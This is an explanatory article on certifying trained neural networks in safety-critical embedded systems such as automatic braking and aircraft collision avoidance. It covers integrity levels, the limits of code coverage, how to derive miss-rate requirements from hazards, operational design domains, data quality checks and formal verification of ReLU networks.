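# Certifying AI components in safety-critical embedded and edge systems

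## Why conventional safety assurance does not cover a trained network

To certify an AI component, a manufacturer shows an assessor or a public authority that a trained model inside a device behaves dependably enough for its task. Such models now run in cars, aircraft, industrial machines and medical devices, where a wrong or late output can injure someone. Engineers in these fields have assured ordinary software for decades, using methods that assume a person first wrote down what the program should do and then wrote the program. An algorithm instead derives a neural network from examples, and most of the difficulty in certifying one follows from this difference.

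In automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera behind the windscreen photographs the road perhaps 30 times a second. A small computer runs a neural network that marks pedestrians and vehicles in each picture, and a short conventional program applies the brakes if it calculates that the car is about to hit one. The computer is an embedded system, meaning that it is built into a device to perform a fixed function with limited memory, power and time. The network runs on this computer and not on a remote server, because a car one second from a collision cannot wait for a mobile connection. Running a model on the device itself is called edge AI. The people inside and in front of the car need the system to have dependability, meaning that trust in its service is justified. Dependability covers reliability (the braking function keeps working), availability (it is ready when the driver sets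 off), safety (it causes no harm), integrity (nobody can improperly alter its program or data) and maintainability (a workshop can repair and update it).

### How conventional assurance works

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system performing its safety functions correctly. Work on it starts with the hazards (US National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2025). An automatic braking system has at least two: it can fail to brake for a pedestrian, and it can brake hard on an empty motorway with a lorry close behind. Engineers assess how likely and how severe the harm from each would be. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, they then derive a safety goal for each hazard and an integrity level, which sets how rigorous the analysis, design and verification must be (*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures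 for Automotive Systems*, 2026).

Each industry has its own scale of integrity levels. The failure-rate targets at the strict end look alike.

| Scale | Where it applies | Levels, mildest to strictest | Typical target at the strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level (SIL) | Industrial equipment, under IEC 61508 | 1 to 4 | Fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, for a function in continuous use |
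| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) | Road vehicles, under ISO 26262 | A to D | Fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour that violate the safety goal |
| Design assurance level (DAL) | Aircraft, under ARP4754 and DO-178C | E to A | Less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight hours |

A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous operation. Engineers calculate such figures by adding up the known failure rates of chips, connectors and sensors, so they can divide a target rate among the parts. Software does not wear out, but a programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. Engineers call this a systematic fault. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) notes that ISO 26262 covers both hardware failures and systematic faults. For systematic faults, the standards mostly prescribe work instead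 of a target failure rate, and they require more work at higher safety levels.

For the braking program, that work might begin with a written requirement to command full braking when the time to collision falls below 0.8 seconds and the closing speed exceeds 10 km/h. Designers break the requirement into smaller ones, and programmers write code for each and link that code to the requirement that justifies it. Code without such a link is suspect because no requirement calls for it.

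Testers then write tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the program's structure that those tests exercise. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. The stricter modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome on its own, as *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. The braking rule has two conditions, and three tests suffice: both true, only the first true, and only the second true. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, if no requirements-based test reaches a statement, this suggests either an unintended function or a gap in the requirements or tests.

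The last two items in the file are the hardware failure budget already described and the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the program can take on the given hardware. This bound is needed because even a correct command to brake must arrive in time to prevent a collision.

### What a trained network is

A feed-forward neural network is a formula that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a picture, into another list, which might include a score for "pedestrian". It consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias to get a sum z, then applies an activation function to z and passes on the result. The most common activation function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Information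 flows one way, from the input through the hidden layers to the output.

A network with two hidden neurons can already do something useful. Let the inputs be a and b, and let the neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, a − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − a).

If the output is h₁ + h₂, the network computes the distance between a and b. For a = 3 and b = 1, it gives 2 + 0 = 2. The weights are all 1 or −1, and no single weight represents distance.

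In practice, a training algorithm sets a network's weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. The algorithm runs the network on labelled examples, measures its errors with a loss function, and slightly adjusts millions or billions of weights to reduce the loss. Inference means running the trained network on new input. The learned component consists of the trained model and the data processing around it. In nearly all certification work so far, the weights stay fixed once the product ships.

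A network with fixed weights is usually deterministic, so the same picture gives the same answer. Writers often call its outputs probabilistic, which can mislead readers. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The uncertainty is about which pictures the camera will deliver and whether the network will answer correctly on those that nobody has tested. Ordinary software raises the same worry in principle, but it has a written specification that defines precisely which outputs are allowed for which inputs, and its readable code gives a reason to expect correct outputs on untested inputs.

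### Where the chain breaks

The first problem is writing the requirements, because nobody has a precise definition, in terms of pixels, of a picture that contains a pedestrian. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) uses pedestrian detection as its example of a task that is hard to specify. In practice, the training examples serve as the specification, which the National Academies observe will always be incomplete because no one can collect every combination of inputs. Treating the dataset as the specification also makes a dataset with no wheelchair users correct by definition, so judging whether the data is adequate takes a requirement that is independent of the data.

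How much this matters depends on the task. Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed too much computation. The developers can check the network against the old algorithm, which gives the right answer for any input, but there is no such reference for the camera in the braking system.

Traceability is also a problem. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map individual weights to the functions they serve, so a trained network cannot meet the DO-178C objectives that require such links. They propose a workaround for Level D, the lowest level at which a failure still has some effect on safety. The network is trained as part of system design, and the software team receives the finished model as a set of low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code. The missing links do not matter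 at Level D because DO-178C applies no objectives to low-level requirements there. The argument is sound, but it does not extend to Levels A to C, where those objectives apply. Treating the weights as a configuration file does not help either, since DO-178C then requires developers to verify all behaviour that results from the file.

Structural coverage fails in a less obvious way, by becoming too easy to achieve. Suppose training had left the small distance network with a faulty weight, so that its output was h₁ + 10h₂. The test a = 3, b = 1 still gives the correct answer, 2, and runs every statement of the program. It even exercises both outcomes of the ReLU, because one neuron is positive and the other is zero, and both use the same code. Coverage is complete, yet the input a = 1, b = 3 gives 20 instead of 2. Code coverage doesn't detect the fault because it measures only which code has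 run, and the fault is in a weight.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found the same thing on real networks. For most of the systems they tested, one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold. By that measure, the same input covered less than 10%. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that one test case can give 100% coverage because every input exercises all neurons to some degree. The two statements are compatible because they use different criteria for coverage. Every neuron computes something on every input, so one test gives 100% coverage if a neuron counts as covered once it has run. Requiring its output to exceed a threshold lowers the figure, by an amount that depends largely on the threshold chosen.

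MC/DC is no better suited to trained networks. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes full coverage as trivial for networks with smooth tanh activations and intractable for ReLU networks. A tanh network has no branches to cover, while a ReLU network has a branch at each neuron if testers count neurons separately, and each added neuron doubles the number of possible on-off patterns.

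Researchers have since devised many finer coverage measures, without establishing that a high score means a safe network. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a prominent one based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding tests at +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the score falls although the testing has become more thorough. The paper's wider objection is that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults. In one experiment, the researchers planted 101 artificial faults in image classifiers. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them. A set of slightly altered pictures, which the measure's inventors had ranked as the weaker of the two, exposed 46, a tiny margin but enough to refute the assumed ranking.

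Because a trained network has no specification to check against and no informative coverage, its assurance depends on generalisation, the ability to perform as required on inputs that played no part in development. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) states that developers can determine generalisation only empirically. They measure the error on test data not used in training and take it as an estimate of the error in use. The estimate is only as good as the match between the test data and the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the component is meant to work. Small differences can matter a great deal. Pei and colleagues describe a steering network that correctly turned left on one picture of a road but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly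 darker version. The National Academies mention a classifier that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. A test set in which the bears also appeared in snow would not have revealed the problem.

Finally, the network that engineers test may differ from the one that ships. Engineers train the network on powerful machines, then convert it to run on the device's more modest hardware, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this conversion can introduce subtle discrepancies.

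The aviation industry put this diagnosis on record in 2021, when a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, reviewed the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems. The review was published as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and, under a second number, as EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). EUROCAE describes it as a gap analysis of why the existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it found traditional development assurance insufficient on its own and raised concerns about whether training data is sufficient, unintended behaviour, explainability and the interface between statistical and conventional components. The document matters mainly because the committee had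 more than 500 members, drawn from manufacturers, regulators and research bodies. The committee went on to draft a standard for machine learning, with publication planned for the end of 2026 according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), slides from a project on the use of Linux in safety applications.

In its 2025 report, which covers several industries, a National Academies committee found that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and interact very little. An error rate of 5% is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, but critical subsystems must achieve failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The committee considers it essentially impossible to close this gap through statistical learning alone.

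The comparison is loose because it sets errors per picture against a failure rate that safety engineers normally count per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, and at 5% about 5,400 of them would be wrong. If any single wrong picture could cause an accident, a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour would allow about one error in 10¹³ pictures. A sensible braking system requires several pictures to agree before it acts, but this helps much less than it would if the errors were independent. A network that misses a pedestrian in an unusual costume will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next thirty pictures too. So the committee's conclusion still holds when failures are counted per hour, at least for perception tasks and for a network working alone.

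### Four kinds of support for a guarantee

Developers who cannot use the conventional chain as it stands can offer an assessor four other things. Each is relevant to a different question, and presenting one as if it were another causes much confusion.

A proof shows that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in an allowed set Y. For the braking camera, X might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y every output that reports the pedestrian. No test campaign could try all those pictures, but the proof covers every one. It does not apply to any picture outside X, however similar that picture looks to a person. It also cannot establish that X contains the pictures the camera will take on the road, and no one can specify the set "all pictures of pedestrians" in order to prove something about it. The National Academies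 add that the methods work only for highly restricted classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks.

A statistical bound limits how often a network fails on realistic inputs, but does not guarantee that it handles every input correctly. For example, developers might establish with 95% confidence that the network misses at most one pedestrian in a thousand among pictures drawn from the same distribution as the test set. They need correct labels for this, but no definition of a pedestrian. Unlike a proof about chosen photographs, the bound covers pictures nobody has seen. But it is an average, so a network can satisfy it and still miss every pedestrian with an umbrella if umbrellas are rare in the test data. Nor does it guarantee a correct result on any single picture. The bound no longer applies when conditions drift away from the test data, and developers cannot detect that drift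 from the bound itself.

Containment shifts the safety claim from the network to the system around it. If the car brakes only when a radar also reports an obstacle, false braking on an empty motorway becomes much rarer, whatever the network does. However, the car misses pedestrians more often, because a miss by either sensor now prevents braking. Letting either sensor trigger braking alone would reverse these effects. Containment therefore supports a claim about a particular hazard, and designers have to check how it affects the others. It also depends on the two channels failing for different reasons. For example, ISO 26262 lets designers meet a strict integrity level with redundant parts of lower level only if those parts are sufficiently independent. Some protective components share the network's weakness. A detector that switches the function off outside its ODD may itself have to use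 a learned model to judge fog or rain from the camera image, and that model makes errors of its own.

The remaining evidence concerns the development process: records of where the data came from, who checked the labels, whether anyone tuned the network on the test set, and which version went into the product. Such records can show that the developers looked for known kinds of mistake and corrected those they found, but they cannot show that the network has any particular property or give a failure rate. Conventional software assurance relies heavily on such evidence, and the long service record of aircraft and cars suggests that the approach works there. Learned components have no comparable record. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, the American aviation regulator, has accordingly objected to the draft aviation standard's emphasis on development process and expects applicants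 to show that the deployed system itself meets measurable requirements, including for its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

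## Turning a safety goal into requirements on the model and its data

To justify a requirement that the network miss at most 1% of pedestrians, engineers must show that this rate is low enough for the car to be acceptably safe. They start from the hazard and divide the tolerable risk step by step until they reach a figure they can test. They also use this analysis to determine what the test data must contain.

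### From a hazard to a miss rate

Suppose the safety analysis allows the braking camera at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour of driving. If the car encounters ten pedestrians an hour for whom it might have to brake, the probability of a dangerous miss must be at most 10⁻⁸ per encounter. Suppose also that the camera captures several frames during each encounter, and the car fails to brake only if the network misses the pedestrian in four consecutive frames. With a miss rate of 1% per frame and independent failures, the probability of four misses is (10⁻²)⁴ = 10⁻⁸, which just meets the limit.

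Without the assumption of independence, the calculation is

P(four misses) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × P(m₃ | m₁, m₂) × P(m₄ | m₁, m₂, m₃),

where m₁ is a miss in the first frame and each later factor is the chance of another miss given those before it. Only the first factor is known to be 0.01. The others are probably much larger, because the scene barely changes between frames and the network tends to repeat its mistake. If they all equal 1, the encounter fails with probability 0.01. This is a million times the budget and means one dangerous miss every ten hours.

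A small group of pedestrians who are hard to detect can invalidate the result. Suppose the network never detects one pedestrian in 1,000 and misses the others independently in 0.9% of frames. The average miss rate per frame is still 1%, but about one encounter in 1,000 now fails, which is 100,000 times the allowed rate. A test that only counts missed frames gives this network the same score as one with independent errors.

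Evidence from real detectors supports the pessimistic view. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes detections at nearby times as highly correlated, because lasting features of the object and its surroundings largely determine whether the detector succeeds. In one example, a detector loses a distant black car for three time steps. Tracking software that assumes independent misses at a rate of 5% lowers its estimated probability that the car exists from 0.999 to 0.11, while software that allows for persistent misses still puts it at 0.875. *Object Permanence in Object Detection Leveraging Temporal Priors at Inference Time* (2022) shows a single-frame detector missing a pedestrian behind a street light for 30 frames. The length of such gaps matters more than the average detection rate. In the car-following scenario in *Modeling Perception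 Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), collisions stopped falling once the lead vehicle was detected in about 75% of frames, while the duration of the gaps had a much larger effect.

### Three published derivations

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives requirements for a system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while they taxi. A malfunction of the warning counts as minor, so aviation guidance tolerates 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how component failures combine, leaves the sign detector 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per taxi operation. The detector receives 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails after seven or more misses. With a miss probability p per image and independent images, the chance of failure is

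P(fail) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12.

This equals the target at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Pai concedes that the images are correlated, but argues that developers can still use the formula to set requirements if they verify those requirements on data that is not independent. This argument holds only because the requirements still include the original target per taxi operation. A network that missed one sign in ten, each time in all 12 images, would meet the limit of 0.1 per image but fail 500 times as often as the target allows. The per-image limit is useful for rejecting poor models early, but supporting the safety claim requires testing on whole sequences.

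*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system that exists only in simulation, requires the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. It also requires that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the network miss no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. The sequence rule is much stricter, because even with independent errors, a 7% miss rate would produce two or more misses in about 4% of sequences rather than the permitted 1%. False detections are limited to 0.1% per image to reduce needless braking, which the project considers very hard for a driver to counteract. These requirements are a good model for phrasing, but the project adapted the figures from an earlier pedestrian detector rather than deriving them from a tolerable accident rate, so they are not evidence that a 7% miss rate is safe.

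*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the most complete chain from a safety goal to requirements on the model. It divides a budget of allowable crashes among hazards, and then among conditions that impair perception. In its example, a car with a laser scanner approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The tracking software drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more frames without braking can cause a crash, so a crash requires at least 14 misses in at most 55 frames.

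| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper bound (99% confidence) | Chance of 14 or more misses, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up less than 5% of the driving but account for almost 90% of the calculated risk. The detector did no worse in them, but the researchers had so few crowded frames that they had to assume a much higher miss rate. Collecting more would be the easiest way to improve the safety argument. Salay and colleagues also state where errors in different frames could plausibly be independent. Errors caused by rain may vary from frame to frame, but a car with an awkwardly reflecting surface can cause the same error repeatedly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same scenario within a specified ODD and treats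 a miss as hazardous only if the vehicle is in a defined region of interest.

### Writing down the operating conditions

These figures hold only within an operational design domain (ODD). Agogino and colleagues characterise an ODD by parameters, the variables that describe the component's input space. Engineers give each parameter a range or a list of permitted values and divide continuous ranges into bands so they can count the data in each. For the braking camera, a simplified ODD might look like this:

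| Factor | Five values |
|---|---|
| Light | Bright sun, overcast, dusk, lit street at night, unlit road at night |
| Weather | Dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snow |
| Distance to pedestrian | 0–10, 10–20, 20–30, 30–40, 40–50 m |
| Part of pedestrian hidden | None, up to 20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% |
| Clothing | Reflective, light, mixed, patterned, dark |
| Car speed | 0–10, 10–20, 20–30, 30–40, 40–50 km/h |

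Six factors with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The simplest measure of coverage is the share of combinations with at least a chosen number of examples. Few projects could record real examples of every combination, so testers often aim only for pairwise coverage, in which every value of each factor occurs at least once with every value of every other factor.

Six factors with five values each need at least 25 test cases to cover every pair of values, because any two factors have 25 pairs. Here 25 cases are also enough. If the values of each factor are numbered from 0 to 4, each case corresponds to one choice of x and y, both from 0 to 4. The six factors then take the remainders of x, y, x + y, x + 2y, x + 3y and x + 4y after division by 5. Any two of these remainders determine x and y, so each pair of values occurs in exactly one case. In practice, testers must also work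 around pairs of values that cannot occur together.

The 25 pairwise cases miss most combinations of three factors. The six factors form 20 groups of three, each with 125 combinations, or 2,500 in total, and the 25 cases contain only 500 of them. If the network fails only when dark clothing, an unlit road and a distance above 40 metres coincide, the pairwise set has a one in five chance of including that combination. Covering all triples takes at least 125 cases. One picture per case is also too few to give a usable failure rate, and testing more combinations does not cover a factor that engineers left off the list.

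Salay and colleagues suggest finding the factors with CV-HAZOP, a method that applies guide words to each step of a vision process to identify how something could disturb it. They would then obtain the frequency of each condition from sources outside the project, such as weather records or vehicle sales. Without these frequencies, developers know from the ODD which conditions to collect but cannot calculate an average risk.

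### What the data must satisfy

Completeness means that the data contains enough examples from every part of the ODD. Developers check it by counting examples for each value of a factor and each pair or triple of values, and by looking for any that are missing. Representativeness means that conditions occur in the data about as often as in use. The usual check compares the distribution of each factor with an independent source, using a chi-squared test for categories or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous quantities. A small sample can pass these tests despite a large mismatch, and a very large one can fail over a trivial difference. Matching each factor separately also does not ensure that combinations of factors match.

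A test set that is representative of actual use contains very few rare cases, which makes it hard to also cover those cases well. A common solution is to collect extra rare cases, measure the miss rate in each condition, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in actual use. Suppose snow makes up 20% of the test images but 1% of driving, and the network misses 10% of pedestrians in snow and 1% otherwise. The raw average miss rate is 2.8%, while the weighted average is 1.09%. Developers should also report the 10% miss rate in snow, because the average hides it.

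Label accuracy limits how low an error rate anyone can demonstrate. In a simple yes-or-no task with true error rate e and a share η of wrong labels, unrelated to the network's errors, the test measures

e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η.

If the network's true error rate e is 0.1% and the label error rate η is 1%, the measured error rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Errors that annotators share with the network are more dangerous because they make the network look better than it is. Suppose the network misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, and the annotators overlook 60 of those 100 because they are hard to see. The test then finds 40 misses among 9,940 labelled pedestrians and reports a miss rate of 0.4% instead of 1%. Having two people label the same pictures separately reveals careless mistakes, but both may overlook a pedestrian in the dark. A second sensor, or a later frame in which the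 pedestrian is closer, provides a better check. Using a similar network to propose the labels makes shared errors more likely.

Finally, the training, validation and test sets must be independent of one another. Developers train the model on the training set, tune it on the validation set and evaluate it on the test set. If they split video frames among the sets at random, near-identical frames end up in different sets, and the model can score well on the test by memorizing training images. They should instead keep all the frames from each journey, and preferably from each place, in a single set, then search for near-duplicates across the sets.

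A test set also becomes less independent as developers reuse it. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate guarantees about unseen data unless developers control it carefully. For example, suppose 20 models each have a true miss rate of 1% for pedestrians and make unrelated errors. On a test set of 10,000 pedestrians, each model would be expected to miss 100, but the best-scoring one will miss only about 81. A log of every access to the test set lets an assessor judge how much developers have used it to select models.

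### How well the checks work in practice

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) managed a project on these questions called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out from May 2022 to May 2024, with EU funding and a budget of €1.475 million (EASA, 2024).

EASA's *MLEAP Final report* describes three use cases. The first transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, with a target word error rate of 10% across noise levels and accents. The second detects dents and lightning damage in photos of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, in which a network has to reproduce existing lookup tables. The team reviewed over 80 references and identified more than 15 factors that influence data completeness and representativeness.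 They tried the most promising methods on small data sets before moving to the aviation data.

No method isolated the effect of even a few of the factors, and all of them needed expert interpretation. The experiments gave useful information about tables and images, but not about numerical representations of speech. The full account, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), adds that almost no dedicated tools exist, so developers have to build indicators from general measures such as entropy or the similarity between samples. It explains that the methods fall short because an objective estimate requires knowing the full extent and distribution of what the data is meant to represent. The lookup tables supply much of this knowledge for ACAS Xu, but nothing comparable exists for damaged aircraft. The team advises using the ODD to specify data before collection, and the trained model's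 errors to find what is still missing.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for analytics and machine learning has since given this work a common vocabulary. Its parts on terminology, quality measures, management requirements and the data process appeared in 2024, and a part on governance followed in 2025. The measures include completeness, accuracy, balance and representativeness. Because the series applies to every industry, developers must set their own acceptance thresholds and justify them from the hazard, including why 67 crowded scenes are enough.

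### Environments that no list can capture

The main objection to this approach is that no list of parameters fully describes a public road. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from a component and the explicit requirements they can write. According to the guidance, even a credible set of concrete safety requirements is very hard to formalise for an open environment. For example, someone carrying a mattress across the road may satisfy every row of the table above and still look unlike anything in the data. Salay and colleagues reserve part of the crash budget for hazards that nobody identified. They suggest that the size of this reserve could be based on an American catalogue of scenarios that leaves out 0.6% of reported crashes. That figure comes from human drivers, though, and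 a network may fail in situations that people find easy.

The usual response is to restrict the ODD and detect departures from it. The simulated braking system is meant only for rural roads and includes a detector that rejects images unlike its training data. Restricting the ODD helps most at sites such as fenced depots, where an operator can keep unlisted objects out. On a public road, a car can check its speed, its location and the time of day with conventional instruments, and switch the function off outside the permitted range. The person with the mattress triggers none of these checks. Only a detector of unfamiliar images might react, and the budget must then include its miss rate on such cases.

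## Proving properties of a trained network

If engineers can write a requirement as numerical conditions, they can use a program called a verifier to check whether the network meets it for every permitted input, including untested ones. The verifier takes the trained network f, a set of inputs X and a set of allowed outputs Y, and tries to determine whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. In practice, it searches for an input in X whose output lies outside Y. Such a counterexample refutes the property, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete verifier settles every property given enough time.

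The most common specification is local robustness. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally-robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each component. The earlier example of pictures close to one photograph from the braking camera is a local robustness property. Specifying it requires a labelled photograph but no definition of a pedestrian.

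Other specifications describe the task itself. In the drone collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, a network receives the distance ρ to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction θ and heading ψ relative to the drone's own heading, and the two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, and the lowest score wins. One safety rule forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues define this situation as

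1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 ft, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 rad, ψ ≥ 3.10 rad, v_own ≥ 980 ft/s, v_int ≥ 960 ft/s.

At these distances and speeds the aircraft are less than a second from meeting, so a proof rules out a gross error but does not show that the network would have warned in time. Showing that also requires a model of how aircraft move. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) combines such a model with bounds on the network's outputs.

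### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU neuron is either active, when it passes on its input sum unchanged, or inactive, when it outputs zero. If the state of every neuron were fixed, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard algorithms could check the property quickly. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

Katz and colleagues prove that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed solution is easy to check but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. They show this by turning a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes whether a clause holds:

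1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

For each clause, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one of the clause's three terms is 1, and 0 if all are 0. "Not c" is computed as 1 − c. The network then adds up the values for all n clauses, and the total is n only if every clause holds. A verifier that decides whether the total can reach n can therefore solve 3-SAT.

The construction must also exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The expression that Katz and colleagues use for this is wrong because it also accepts 0.5. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero fixes the error, since this expression is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The theorem still holds, but it concerns the worst case, and many networks that engineers want to verify are much easier.

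### Bounds, relaxations and case splits

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how modern verifiers work. Let

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1, and suppose the requirement is y ≤ 2.5.

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes a lower and an upper bound through the network. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs at most 2 and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The two neurons cannot both reach 2 at once, since the first does so only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1. Interval propagation does not account for this because it bounds the neurons separately.

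Linear relaxation preserves much of the connection by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. If a neuron's sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output never rises above the line joining its values at the two ends:

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel and the bound drops from 4 to 3, which is still too high.

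Branch and bound now splits the problem into cases. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and relaxing the second gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which proves this case. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x₁ + x₂, but relaxing the second still gives a bound of 3, so the verifier splits the second neuron too. When x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, y equals 2x₁, and otherwise it equals x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 2, so the requirement holds. The input (1, 0) gives 2, so 2 is the true maximum, and the same input would have been a counterexample to the requirement y ≤ 1.5. The proof took three cases instead of four. In a large network, whether a proof finishes often depends on closing cases early.

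Verifiers based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. One such verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. It represents a neuron's sum and output as two variables, allows them to be temporarily inconsistent and repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits a neuron into cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons often determined the states of all the rest.

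Mixed-integer programming gives each neuron a switch b, which is either 0 or 1. For a neuron in the example with sum z and output h, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2b, h ≤ z + 2(1 − b).

Setting b to 1 forces h = z, and setting it to 0 forces h = 0. If the solver temporarily allows fractional values of b, the largest possible h is z/2 + 1, the same line used in the relaxation. The solver then branches on the switches.

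Abstract interpretation passes a set of inputs through the network layer by layer, using a simple shape to enclose every value the network can reach. With intervals, the shape is a box. A zonotope, a box-like shape with slanted sides, also records how neurons depend on shared inputs, and in the example it gives an upper bound of 3. Without case splits, this approach is sound but incomplete, because the verifier returns "unknown" when the enclosure is too loose.

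Today's strongest tools combine these methods. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the winner, α,β-CROWN, as combining linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. The line that bounds a ReLU from below can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the tool adjusts these slopes to tighten the final bound. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming.

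### The collision avoidance networks

ACAS Xu became the standard test case for verifiers because its networks are small and have few inputs, each with a physical meaning. The original lookup table needs more than 2 GB of memory, while the 45 networks that could replace it need less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers.

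Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked each on the networks to which it applied.

| Property | Networks tested | Result in 2017 | Total time for finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 4.6 days |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
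| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
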